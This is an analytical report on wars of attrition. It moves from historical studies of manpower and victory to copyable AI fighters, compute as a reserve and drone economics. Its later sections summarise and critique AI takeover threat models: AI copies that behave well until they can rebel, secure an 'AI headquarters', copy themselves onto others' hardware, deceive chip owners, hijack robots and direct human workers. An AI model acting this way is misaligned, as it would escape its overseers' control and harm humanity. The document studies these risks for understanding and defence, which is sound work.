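In *How Initiators End Their Wars*, Slantchev (2004) studied the length and outcomes of 104 interstate wars from 1816 to 1991. The longer a war lasted, the worse the state that started it tended to do. The Confederacy and Germany in both world wars fit this pattern. But Slantchev was testing theories in which governments learn about their enemy's strength by fighting, so his result does not show that the attackers ran out of soldiers.

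Studies of victory have concentrated on democracy. In *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory* (1998), Reiter and Stam tested whether democracies win more often because they fight better or because they choose easier wars. They found that democracies were more likely to win, especially in wars they had started. Their later book used 197 cases, each covering one state in one war, and graded governments on a scale from −10 to 10.

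Desch doubts that democracies win wars because they are democratic. Using similar data, he finds that the more democratic side won 36 of 51 wars with a clear winner, or 71 per cent. He also cites a study by Ivan Arreguín-Toft in which the stronger side won nearly 71 per cent of interstate wars from 1800 to 1998. The more democratic side was often also the stronger one, or had a powerful ally. The Soviet Union, for example, did most of the fighting against Germany in a war that is coded as a victory for the democracies. States with larger populations often had greater output too, so the effects of population and output are also hard to separate.

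The sample also leaves out most of the wars relevant here. According to Desch, Reiter and Stam's 197 cases do not include Korea or the Iran–Iraq War. The American Civil War was not an interstate war, and the invasion of Ukraine came too late to be included. Of the relevant wars, only the two world wars and China's defeat in 1894–95 remain.

Beckley's study of battles found that armies from richer countries fought better man for man, and he later extended the argument to whole states. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), he argues that a country's output overstates its power if most of it goes to feeding, policing and protecting its own people. He prefers to measure net resources, which are what is left after those costs, and estimates them roughly by multiplying total output by output per head. This estimate predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200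 years better than gross measures did.

Beckley's measure of net resources multiplies a country's output by its output per head. Harrison's figures allow a test of this measure on two wars. In 1938 China had about 1.4 times the output of Japan and its colonies but less than half the output per head, so its net resources were below 0.7 of Japan's. That fits China's poor performance. The Soviet Union had about the same output as Germany but 0.4 times the output per head, so its net resources were only 0.4 of Germany's. On that measure, it should have lost easily. Help from its allies explains part of why it didn't, but it had stopped the German advance on Moscow before much of their aid arrived.

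### How the choice of wars affects the answer

The three famous cases became examples of victory by numbers because the larger side won. This report includes the later cases partly because the larger side did not win. Cases chosen by their outcomes can show how greater numbers decide a war and what can prevent that, but not how often the larger side wins.

Governments also choose which wars to fight. According to Harrison, the attackers in the two world wars always planned for a short campaign, hoping to win before their enemies' greater resources could make a difference. The wars that became long were therefore the ones in which this plan had failed.

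Suppose that ten small states attack larger ones. Six win within months, and the other four wars become long struggles, three of which the larger side wins. A study of only the long wars would find that the larger side won 75 per cent of the time, but it won only 30 per cent of all ten wars. Both figures would be correct, but the first leaves out the six wars that the smaller side won quickly.

The opposite bias is harder to measure. A small state that sees no prospect of a quick victory will usually avoid war or give in. Czechoslovakia gave up its borderlands to Germany in 1938 without fighting, so lists of wars omit what Germany's superior strength achieved there. If many weak states do this, such lists understate the value of numbers.

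There are also too few long industrial wars for a proper test. The table has eight rows, while five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways. Two of the rows belong to the same war, and Russia or the Soviet Union appears in three. Harrison thinks the link between economic strength and victory was unusually strong between 1914 and 1945. Earlier societies were too poor to put half their income into a war, and since 1945 a small rich state or a large poor one has been able to acquire nuclear weapons.

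### Which conditions are necessary?

**Manpower reserves can decide a war only if it is long and has no early knockout.** These two conditions overlap, since an early knockout is the most common reason a war is short. Both are necessary because people who are still untrained when the war ends cannot affect it. France in 1940 is the clearest example, and nothing in the other cases contradicts it.

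**Larger reserves can decide a war only if the government can keep drawing on its people.** Russia in 1917 still had millions of men it had not called up, but it could neither use most of them well nor rely on the soldiers it had. What gives a government this ability is much less certain. Fear of the enemy, control of food, coercion and fair treatment of soldiers all seem to have helped in some cases, but none explains every case.

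**Industry or allies that can equip the men are helpful and perhaps necessary.** No state in the table won a long war without one or the other. However, a larger army can achieve a good deal with poor equipment for a few months, as China did when it drove back a much better-armed enemy in the winter of 1950. Whether the weapons are made at home seems to matter little, since Iraq imported most of its arms.

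**It is unproven that numbers decide only when both sides have similar weapons.** For the war to end in exhaustion, the exchange ratio must stay below break-even, but a poorly armed army can sometimes keep it there by digging in, moving at night or avoiding open ground. A large enough gap in weapons would presumably defeat any number of men, but none of these wars shows how large.

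## What happens to attrition when the fighters can be copied?

When the Confederacy and Germany ran short of soldiers, they had to call up boys and older men because they couldn't make the next generation grow up faster. A copy of an AI model is much easier to replace than a soldier, and it differs in other ways that matter in a war of attrition.

| | Soldier | Copy of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
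| Time to produce | about eighteen years, then months of training | months to train the model, then almost no time for each copy |
| Cost | pay, food, training, and the work he would have done at home | chips and electricity |
| Skill after a loss | dies with him | stays in the weights |
| Equipment | can fight, badly, with very little | does nothing without a chip and power |
| Weaknesses | differ from man to man | the same in every copy |

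The difference in cost between people and AI is easiest to see in office work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimated in October 2025 that an hour of debugging cost $50 to $100 with a software engineer and $1 to $10 with GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model. A program that debugs code cannot hold a trench, so these savings may not carry over to fighting.

In a long war the difference in skill may matter more. Lee's army in 1864 and the German army in 1918 both got worse as they lost their veterans. The owner of a model could lose every running copy and still have the skill stored in the weights, losing only what the copies had learned since their last backup. But an enemy who steals the weights gains more than he would by capturing a pilot, because with suitable chips he can run the same model as often as he likes.

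Copied fighters depend on equipment much more than human soldiers do. A rifleman who runs out of ammunition can still dig, hide or walk home, but a copy can't do anything without a working chip and electricity. It also needs a drone, a vehicle or a network connection to affect anything outside the data centre.

### The reserve becomes hardware

Suppose one million copies run in 100 data centres, with 10,000 in each. An enemy who breaks into the network and deletes 100,000 copies achieves very little, because the owner can restart them from the stored weights. But if the enemy destroys ten data centres, the owner can run only 900,000 copies until the chips are replaced.

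If restarting the 100,000 deleted copies takes an hour, the owner loses 100,000 hours of work. If replacing the ten data centres takes a year, the owner loses 876 million hours, or 8,760 times as much. Destroyed chips are the irrecoverable loss, while a deleted copy is like a lightly wounded man who returns to duty the same day.

The exhaustion formula, T = R / (L − g), still works for chips instead of men, but the intake can be much larger relative to the reserve. In the earlier example, the small state's yearly intake was 13 per cent of its reserve. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so the intake was about 200 per cent of the stock at the start of the year. An owner who received chips at that rate could lose twice his original stock in a year and still have as many as he started with. No human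 population can grow that fast. But this was the rate in peacetime, and an enemy would attack the factories and shipping routes that made it possible.

A force of copied fighters also has no reserve of untrained recruits. The small state in the earlier example still had its army at full strength when its reserves ran out, but if every chip is already in use, capacity falls as soon as the enemy destroys the first data centre.

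The nearest equivalent of a manpower reserve is compute doing civilian work. Epoch AI thinks the five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably ran smaller companies' models and the systems that choose what people see on social media. A government could requisition those chips and prepare them for military use far more easily than it could turn a farmer into a soldier. But their civilian work would stop, so the government would face the same choice as it does with draft-exempt workers. Compute was already scarce in the spring of 2026, when chip rental prices were about 30 per cent higher than at the start of the year.

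### How many robots stay in the field?

An army can copy a robot's software almost for free, but it has to build each robot's body. Once production and losses are steady, the number of robots in the field equals monthly production multiplied by the average number of months a robot lasts. A state that builds 50,000 robots a month, each lasting two months, keeps 100,000 in the field.

The same rule applies to soldiers. Russia had about 720,000 men in the war against Ukraine in 2025 and recruited about 30,000 a month. If its force had stayed the same size, the average man would have served for two years.

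Suppose a country builds 50,000 robots a month and each lasts two months in the field, which sustains a force of 100,000. An enemy can cut that force to 50,000 by halving the robots' service to one month or by destroying half the factories. A stockpile can delay the decline. If the robots last only one month, the country needs 100,000 new ones a month to maintain its force, 50,000 more than it can build. With 600,000 in storage, it can cover the difference for a year, according to the same exhaustion formula that applies to reserves of people.

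Many drones still need people to fly them. *One Operator, Many Platforms*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that armies can replace cheap drones faster than they could replace older weapons, but that human attention limits how many they can use. If 1,000 operators can each control ten drones instead of one, the number of drones in the air grows from 1,000 to 10,000 without any new recruits. With software that needs no operator, the limit would be how many drones the state can build and supply.

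Being able to copy fighters could help a country with a small army and a large industry. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many cheap, expendable machines could let the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) expects production of cheap, precise weapons to accelerate. In such a war, the side that could build more machines would have the larger force, even if it had fewer people.

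### How many copies could run?

Estimates range from about a hundred thousand to several hundred million, partly because they count different things.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known high estimate in 2022. He argued that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He divided the compute needed for training by the compute needed to run one copy. For example, if training takes 10³⁰ operations and each copy uses 10¹⁴ a second, the training compute could run about 320 million copies for a year.

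The answer is so large because the training run is enormous. Epoch AI estimates that the chips OpenAI used to run models in 2025 could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day, so 10³⁰ operations would take them more than 270 years.

Epoch AI made its own estimate in October 2025, based on existing chips. It first estimated how many tokens, or pieces of words, GPT-5 produced in a day, once from OpenAI's chips and once from the number of messages ChatGPT sent, and settled on about 19 trillion.

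It then had to decide how many tokens equal a day of human work, and tried two answers:

- People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On that basis, GPT-5 did the work of about 80 million people.
- On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. This gives only 2.4 to 24 million people.

The combined estimate has a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides the available compute by the amount a human brain is thought to use, gives about 100,000 for the same chips.

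Epoch AI calls its calculation speculative. The calculation covers only the tasks that GPT-5 could do, and it measures days of work rather than the number of copies. If each copy produced 100 tokens a second, generating 19 trillion tokens a day would take about 2.2 million copies running around the clock.

AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, came with a compute forecast in which the leading company can run about a million copies of its model by the end of 2027, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a human. Judged by speed alone, those copies would equal 50 million people. The forecast is harder to check than Epoch AI's because it concerns chips that manufacturers had not yet made and a model that nobody had trained.

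The table gives newer estimates of how much hardware there was in December 2025, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Each unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The last column is based on an assumed world total of 16 million units in operation.

| Developer | Median estimate (millions) | 90% interval (millions) | Share of world total |
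|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 | – | 38% |

The world total is uncertain too. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million units by then, but some were not yet running. If chips took six months rather than three to enter service, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers had about half of them.

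OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 to run models, or about 870,000 units of compute by the end of the year. The estimate of 7 million digital workers was based on 480,000 units, so the same method would now give nearly 13 million workers. If all 16 million units in the world ran only GPT-5, the method would give about 230 million. That is more than six times the number of people who served in the Soviet forces in 1941–45, although very little of the work GPT-5 could do was soldiering.

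### RAND's case for quantity

Armies have long argued over whether to buy many simple weapons or a few advanced ones. Montgomery, Sharp and Hacker (2024) describe the Pentagon's plans for cheap uncrewed weapons as a bet on many simple ones. Burdette and six co-authors at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argue in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026) that AI could also shift the balance toward many simple weapons.

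RAND estimates that a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. The robotic fighter needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support, and it has no pilot to train. An air force could also store it for years like a missile, testing it occasionally, whereas pilots have to keep flying to stay in practice.

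The rest of the argument relies on Lanchester's square law, under which a force's strength rises with the square of its numbers. RAND's example is the Me 262, the German jet fighter of the Second World War. It was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D, so the Americans needed only three times as many aircraft to match it. RAND suggests that nine to one is probably about the largest advantage in quality a side could have over a sophisticated enemy.

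ScienceBlog also describes a future battle between 300 jets and 950 cheaper drones, in which each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone. It says the drones win "every time", but they win only if the square law holds.

| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of 300 jets | 9 × 300² = 810,000 | 9 × 300 = 2,700 |
| Strength of 950 drones | 950² = 902,500 | 950 |
| Survivors | about 304 drones | about 194 jets |
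| Drones needed to match the jets | 900 | 2,700 |

Which force is cheaper also depends on the choice of law. For a drone force to match the jets at a lower total cost, each drone must cost less than a third as much as a jet under the square law, and less than a ninth as much under the linear law. If a jet costs as much as a J-20 and a drone costs 4.7 times less, the drone force is cheaper under the square law but more expensive under the linear law.

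Historical evidence gives little support to the square law in air combat. Losses in the Battle of Britain, the Pacific air war and the Korean War did not follow it, and massing aircraft did not bring the advantage it predicts. Drones that share all their sensor data might concentrate their fire better than human pilots did, but no battle between large robotic air forces has tested this.

Another reason for doubt is that RAND itself expects AI to help armies hide as well as find targets. Software could direct swarms of decoys, create false radio traffic, and move real units when no satellite is overhead. If drones cannot tell targets from decoys, they are like Lanchester's artillery shelling a wood, and the linear law is the better guide. Decoys would still favour the side that can build large numbers of cheap things, but the 950 drones might no longer beat the 300 jets.

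RAND's conclusions are more cautious than the example suggests. According to the report's key findings, as published by Homeland Security Newswire, cheap machines could gain a growing cost advantage "for some applications", while expensive systems keep important roles. RAND calls its assessment preliminary and warns that armies will have to accept losing drones and stop adding expensive features to them. If a drone came to cost half as much as a jet, the cheaper force would lose its cost advantage even under the square law.

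### One flaw in every copy

Copying preserves a model's mistakes as well as its skill. Suppose an army has 1,000 robots, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a battle. If the failures are independent, the army will lose about ten robots and almost never more than 25. Now suppose all 1,000 run the same model, and the enemy has a 1 per cent chance in each battle of finding a trick that disables them all. The average loss is still ten, but the army loses every robot in one battle out of a hundred.

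Identical copies that receive the same input will usually make the same mistake, whereas some human soldiers notice a trick that fools others. Human armies have shared weaknesses too. The Chinese divisions in Korea, for example, all ran short of supplies after about a week.

RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that attacks that disrupt, deny or manipulate military AI could undermine stability between states, and that researchers have paid little attention to this danger. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI's weaknesses are similar to those of existing computer networks. The consequences become more serious when an army depends on AI to see, decide and act.

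Copying also makes flaws faster to fix. Once engineers have found a flaw and tested a correction, they can send the new weights to every robot they can reach, which is much quicker than retraining human soldiers. Robots cut off by jamming will keep the old version. An army could limit the damage from a shared flaw by using several different models, but it would have to train and maintain them all.

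### A few large targets

Real computing power is much easier to knock out than the 100 equal data centres in the example, because it is more concentrated. At the end of 2025, one Amazon campus in Indiana provided roughly 40 per cent of the compute Anthropic used, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. SpaceXAI had the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s, nearly 90 per cent of its total, in two data centres in Memphis. Losing a single site could therefore do far more damage than losing ten data centres did in the example.

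An enemy could stop the chips without hitting them by cutting off the electricity to their data centres. OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. The Atlantic Council study says that an enemy can attack data, algorithms and computing power by cyber, physical and electromagnetic means. It also considers nuclear weapons as a way to disable military AI with an electromagnetic pulse.

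Chips can enter service quickly once they arrive. CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it took only weeks. But that speed requires a finished building, enough electricity and a supply of new chips. A chip factory takes years to build, and one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan.

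Few states could replace all this by themselves. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, Matan Chorev of RAND argues that no emerging power has all the chips, compute, capital, talent and energy needed to develop the most advanced AI. He expects even the United States and China to keep depending on other countries for important inputs. If a war cut off those supplies, a state could have the weights of an excellent model but fewer chips each month to run it on.

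## Would a conflict between humans and AI be a war of attrition?

Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies comes from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He argues there that AI systems could defeat humanity even if they were no more intelligent than people, because they could come to have more workers and more resources. He leaves aside whether they would ever try. For the sake of argument, he supposes that AI systems can do anything a person can do from a computer, and that for some reason they cooperate to overthrow humanity. The rest follows in five steps:

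1. The first developer runs its several hundred million copies. They would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces.
2. The copies earn money to pay for more hardware, and they find ways to run more copies on each chip. Their number could soon reach billions.
3. People put AI to work throughout the economy, perhaps in robots and military drones too. The AIs mostly behave well in this period, like a population that hates its government but waits to rebel until it has a real chance.
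4. The AIs obtain an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. Human allies might hold it for them.
5. From there they build or take over enough weapons to overpower everyone else, with help from the AIs that people are still trying to use.

An AI revolt would probably fail without a headquarters, because people could attack or switch off the few places that hold most of the servers. Karnofsky doubts that keeping the number of AIs small would remove the danger, since an escaped AI could copy itself onto other people's hardware. But chips were scarce in spring 2026, so an escaped AI would have had to outbid or displace someone already using them.

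At the start, people would outnumber AI copies. The world has about 5 billion people of working age, or 17 for each of 300 million copies. If the number of copies tripled every year, as the world's stock of AI compute did in 2025, the copies would catch up in a little over two and a half years. But for most of that time, their numbers would grow only because people were making chips and building data centres for them.

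### Objections to the scenario

Karnofsky's scenario leaves out most of what governments would do. Any country without human-level AI would see a rival's AI as a threat, and might steal it, copy it or sabotage the project. The first developer might be ahead for only six months to two years, which is little time to build a huge force unopposed. The current division of compute supports this objection, since even OpenAI, the largest user, had only about a tenth of the world's total at the end of 2025. But rivalry could also help a hostile AI. A frightened government might put its AI in guarded sites with their own power supply, which would serve a hostile AI well as a headquarters, and a country racing to catch up would spend less time making its AI safe.

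Hundreds of millions of new AI workers would also be hard to use. A firm that suddenly gained a million researchers would have to divide up the work, check it and keep the researchers out of each other's way. Their designs would then have to be prototyped, tested and manufactured, which takes time however many copies worked on them. These problems are a good reason to doubt that factories and weapons would multiply quickly. They are a weaker reason to think people would be safe, because far fewer AIs could do great harm if they controlled something important.

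The AIs also might not act as one side. Copies of the same model could predict one another well, which should make cooperation easier. But companies would train their models differently, and even people, who have lived together for hundreds of thousands of years, often fail to trust each other. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents had acted together in one incident, so large groups of AIs can cooperate in some conditions. Hiding a common plan for years would be much harder than joining in one incident.

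Evidence on whether AI could spread by itself is limited too. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on individual skills they would need in order to copy themselves to other machines. Models have passed some of these tests, but the institute cautions that this does not show they could complete the whole process under real conditions.

Karnofsky thinks total numbers and resources would decide a conflict between humans and AI, much as many historians think they decided Germany's defeats. Some writers instead expect AI to win too quickly for reserves to matter. Others think AI would depend on human workers for so long that people could outlast it, and still others think people could lose control without a war.

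### Would it last long?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI would defeat humanity quickly. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains their comparison with Stockfish, a chess program. People can predict that Stockfish will beat a human player even though they can't predict its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superhuman AI would beat humanity in the same way, perhaps with technology that people have not thought of.

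They also tell a fictional story in which an AI no cleverer than a "moderately genius human" wins. The AI can make coordinated copies of itself almost instantly, think much faster than people and work without rest. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject the idea that AI would first have to grow into a whole civilisation. They say that the hard part is getting a computer to solve a problem at all, and that speed and volume soon follow.

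An AI could also choose when to attack. Germany planned for short wars in 1914 and 1941 and misjudged its enemies both times. A more patient attacker with better information might wait until it was almost certain to win in days or weeks. Humanity's reserves would then matter as little as those of the French and British empires did in May 1940.

The chess comparison assumes too much because chess players start with equal pieces. A strong human can beat Stockfish if the engine starts without its queen. An AI that started with no army and few factories would have a similar disadvantage, and nobody knows how much intelligence would make up for it. According to a review in Lawfare, it is also unsettled whether an AI with goals opposed to humanity's would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

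People are also numerous and widely scattered. In 2025, a RAND team studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team initially hypothesized that AI could not do this. It concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. It could not rule out extinction through disease or extreme climate change, though causing it either way would be immensely difficult.

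Humans could be defeated long before they were extinct. Vermeer notes that a disease which killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. The survivors might eventually rebuild the population, but they could hardly continue a war. Russia stopped fighting after losing about 1 per cent of its population. So although the RAND study is good evidence that killing everyone would be hard, it is much weaker evidence that people would win a long war.

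### Would the weapons be comparable?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gives the best argument that such a conflict might be a war of attrition. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly where they are, even though medicine in the same scenario cures cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he says, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

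He applies this to disease. If cleaner air cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid warning of infection by a factor of 3, and better immunity by a factor of 1.5, together they would cut it by a factor of 18. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others, so even measles would stop spreading. Software might also become easier to defend, because developers with good enough AI could find most of the dangerous flaws before releasing a program.

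Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI from attacking if it already had a powerful position to lose, though he does not expect people to win easily. His argument holds only if the leading AI does not control local defences, cannot break into all of them at once, and does not persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves.

Karnofsky makes a strong argument that AIs would not keep each other in check if they cooperated and shared goals that conflict with humanity's. The defenders' AIs would then belong to the other side. RAND warned in September 2025 that a software update might be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. Each robot taken over would both shrink the human force and enlarge the AI's. If people had 1,000 armed robots and the AI had 500, taking over 300 would give the AI a lead of 800 to 700. Comparable weapons would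 therefore help people only as long as they could trust the systems that operated them.

An exchange ratio would also be hard to calculate because both sides would depend on the same power stations, so destroying a station could hurt both.

### Who would hold the industry?

A RAND report argues that to cause human extinction, an AI would need, among other things, to be able to keep operating without human support. That would take working power stations, mines, chip factories and repair crews. People currently run almost all of these, which is the main reason to think they could outlast AI.

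In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could run all this without people. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance within twenty years at less than 10 per cent, and his median estimate is fifty years.

Part of their disagreement is about robots. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software, which could improve quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind. Human hands have a fine sense of touch, and a human body can work for decades and heal small injuries. A robot whose elbow wears out after a week would be nearly useless in a remote mine with nobody to repair it. Lee also mentions the small delivery robots he saw on a university campus six years earlier,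 which worked well. He expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still are not.

To see how much the growth rate matters, suppose factories make 10,000 useful humanoid robots in the first year and none ever breaks.

| Growth in yearly production | Total after 10 years | Time to reach 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| doubles each year | 10 million | about 13 years |
| triples each year | 295 million | about 9 years |

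Lee thinks going from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots would take ten to twenty years, close to the result of the doubling calculation. Breakdowns would slow this down, and AI-run factories might speed it up.

Knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of what the workers know is not written down. Cotra expects companies to train AI on the tasks these workers do, since chip production is too slow to meet demand and automating it would be profitable. She also thinks a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

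How long people would have to hold out depends on which part of industry the AI could not run. If it had a week's fuel and no other source of power, it would stop within a week. If it could keep the power on but could not make chips, and a fifth of its original chips failed each year, it would last five years by the exhaustion formula. By then it might have learned to make chips, or forced people to make them.

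An AI might not need to replace human workers if it could direct them. Cotra and Lee discuss people who wear cameras and earpieces and do as the AI tells them. Lee thinks this would become technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. He thinks it would still take tens of millions of people, spread across every mine, forest and cable route that industry relies on, and he hopes they would refuse. The people who worked for the AI would be its manpower reserve, and it would have to keep them obedient.

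### Which side could keep drawing on its reserve?

In principle people have the larger reserve, but nobody commands it. Even the Entente could use only a small part of its population. Humanity has never fought as one side, and its governments would have to cooperate while they suspected each other of trying to control the AI. Some people would probably help the AI for money, out of fear or because they believed in its cause.

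Switching off AI would also mean giving up the work it was doing. If AI did a twentieth of a country's work, switching it off would cause a recession. If it ran the power grid, the hospitals and the delivery of food, switching it off could cause more immediate harm than the AI had yet done. A government might then hesitate because it needed that work, which is also why Germany kept 2 million men exempted from military service in its factories in 1918.

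The chips in the AI's reserve would belong to other people. To use more of them, the AI would have to earn the money to pay for them, deceive the owners or take control. Once it had the chips, it would have little trouble with morale unless training had given its copies conflicting goals, because the copies would not demand leave or worry about home as soldiers do.

Which side has the better reserve would therefore depend on when the war happened. A long war favours people while they can still run the economy without AI and AI can't run it without them. As people come to depend on AI, and AI learns to run the economy without them, the advantage passes to AI. A long war in 2046 would be very different from one in 2026, even if the two sides' populations hadn't changed.

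### Losing power without a war

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI ever rebelled. In its view, governments and markets serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. States have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and have had to offer something in return, such as schools and political rights. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. If AI did the work instead, most people would lose their income and their bargaining power.

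Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to those that handed decisions to AI, and states would face similar pressure from their rivals. Companies that profited from AI could use their money to influence the laws that might otherwise restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens because they hardly tax them. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but no longer influence what happens. In the worst version, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can pay more.

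German workers had this kind of leverage in 1916, as did the Petrograd garrison in 1917. A government with automated factories would have had no reason to make concessions to the workers, and one with automated soldiers might have survived the garrison's mutiny.

The comparison with oil states is less convincing. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy because its institutions were strong before the money arrived. Today's democracies may also be able to tax AI profits and share them out while voters still have power. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would last, since the AI's owners would be increasingly able to resist the tax. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption. A chip shortage or a war between states could give people years to respond.

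If "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) is right, the size of the human reserve would matter most before any fighting, because governments and employers that need people have a reason to take their interests into account. There would be no war of attrition, because people would have handed over the factories and the weapons themselves.

### What would change the answer

Cotra wants someone to estimate how many people could disappear today without stopping the AIs, and to repeat the estimate as automation advances. She guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, a small group of willing or coerced workers could keep a hostile AI running. The rest of humanity would then lose much of its power to stop the AI by withholding what it needs, well before AI could run without any people.

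Robot production would show part of this change. Lee would revise his forecast if cheap, reliable humanoid robots began to multiply quickly, even if their hands were clumsy. He gives less weight to specialised machines because they usually leave a person to do the last 1 per cent of the job. Cotra thinks specialised machines also matter, since each one can reduce the number of workers AI relies on.

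AI could stop depending on humans for chips long before it stops depending on them for power, or the other way around. A fully automated chip factory would still need electricity, chemicals and spare parts from outside. If automated plants supplied all of these too, humans would find it much harder to cut off the AI's supplies.

People also need to keep the ability to work without AI. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, advise organisations to check whether they could put people back in charge of decisions, and to keep the expertise to do so. Such checks would be useful against both a sudden revolt and the gradual loss that Kulveit and his co-authors describe.

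It is harder to tell which side would benefit if compute were more spread out. When most of it is in a few large data centres, people have only a few sites to shut down, but an AI that gained control of them would have most of the world's supply. Buterin wants many groups to have capable AI so that no single system gets far ahead of the others. That would give people more ways to defend themselves, but it would also give a hostile AI more places to hide.
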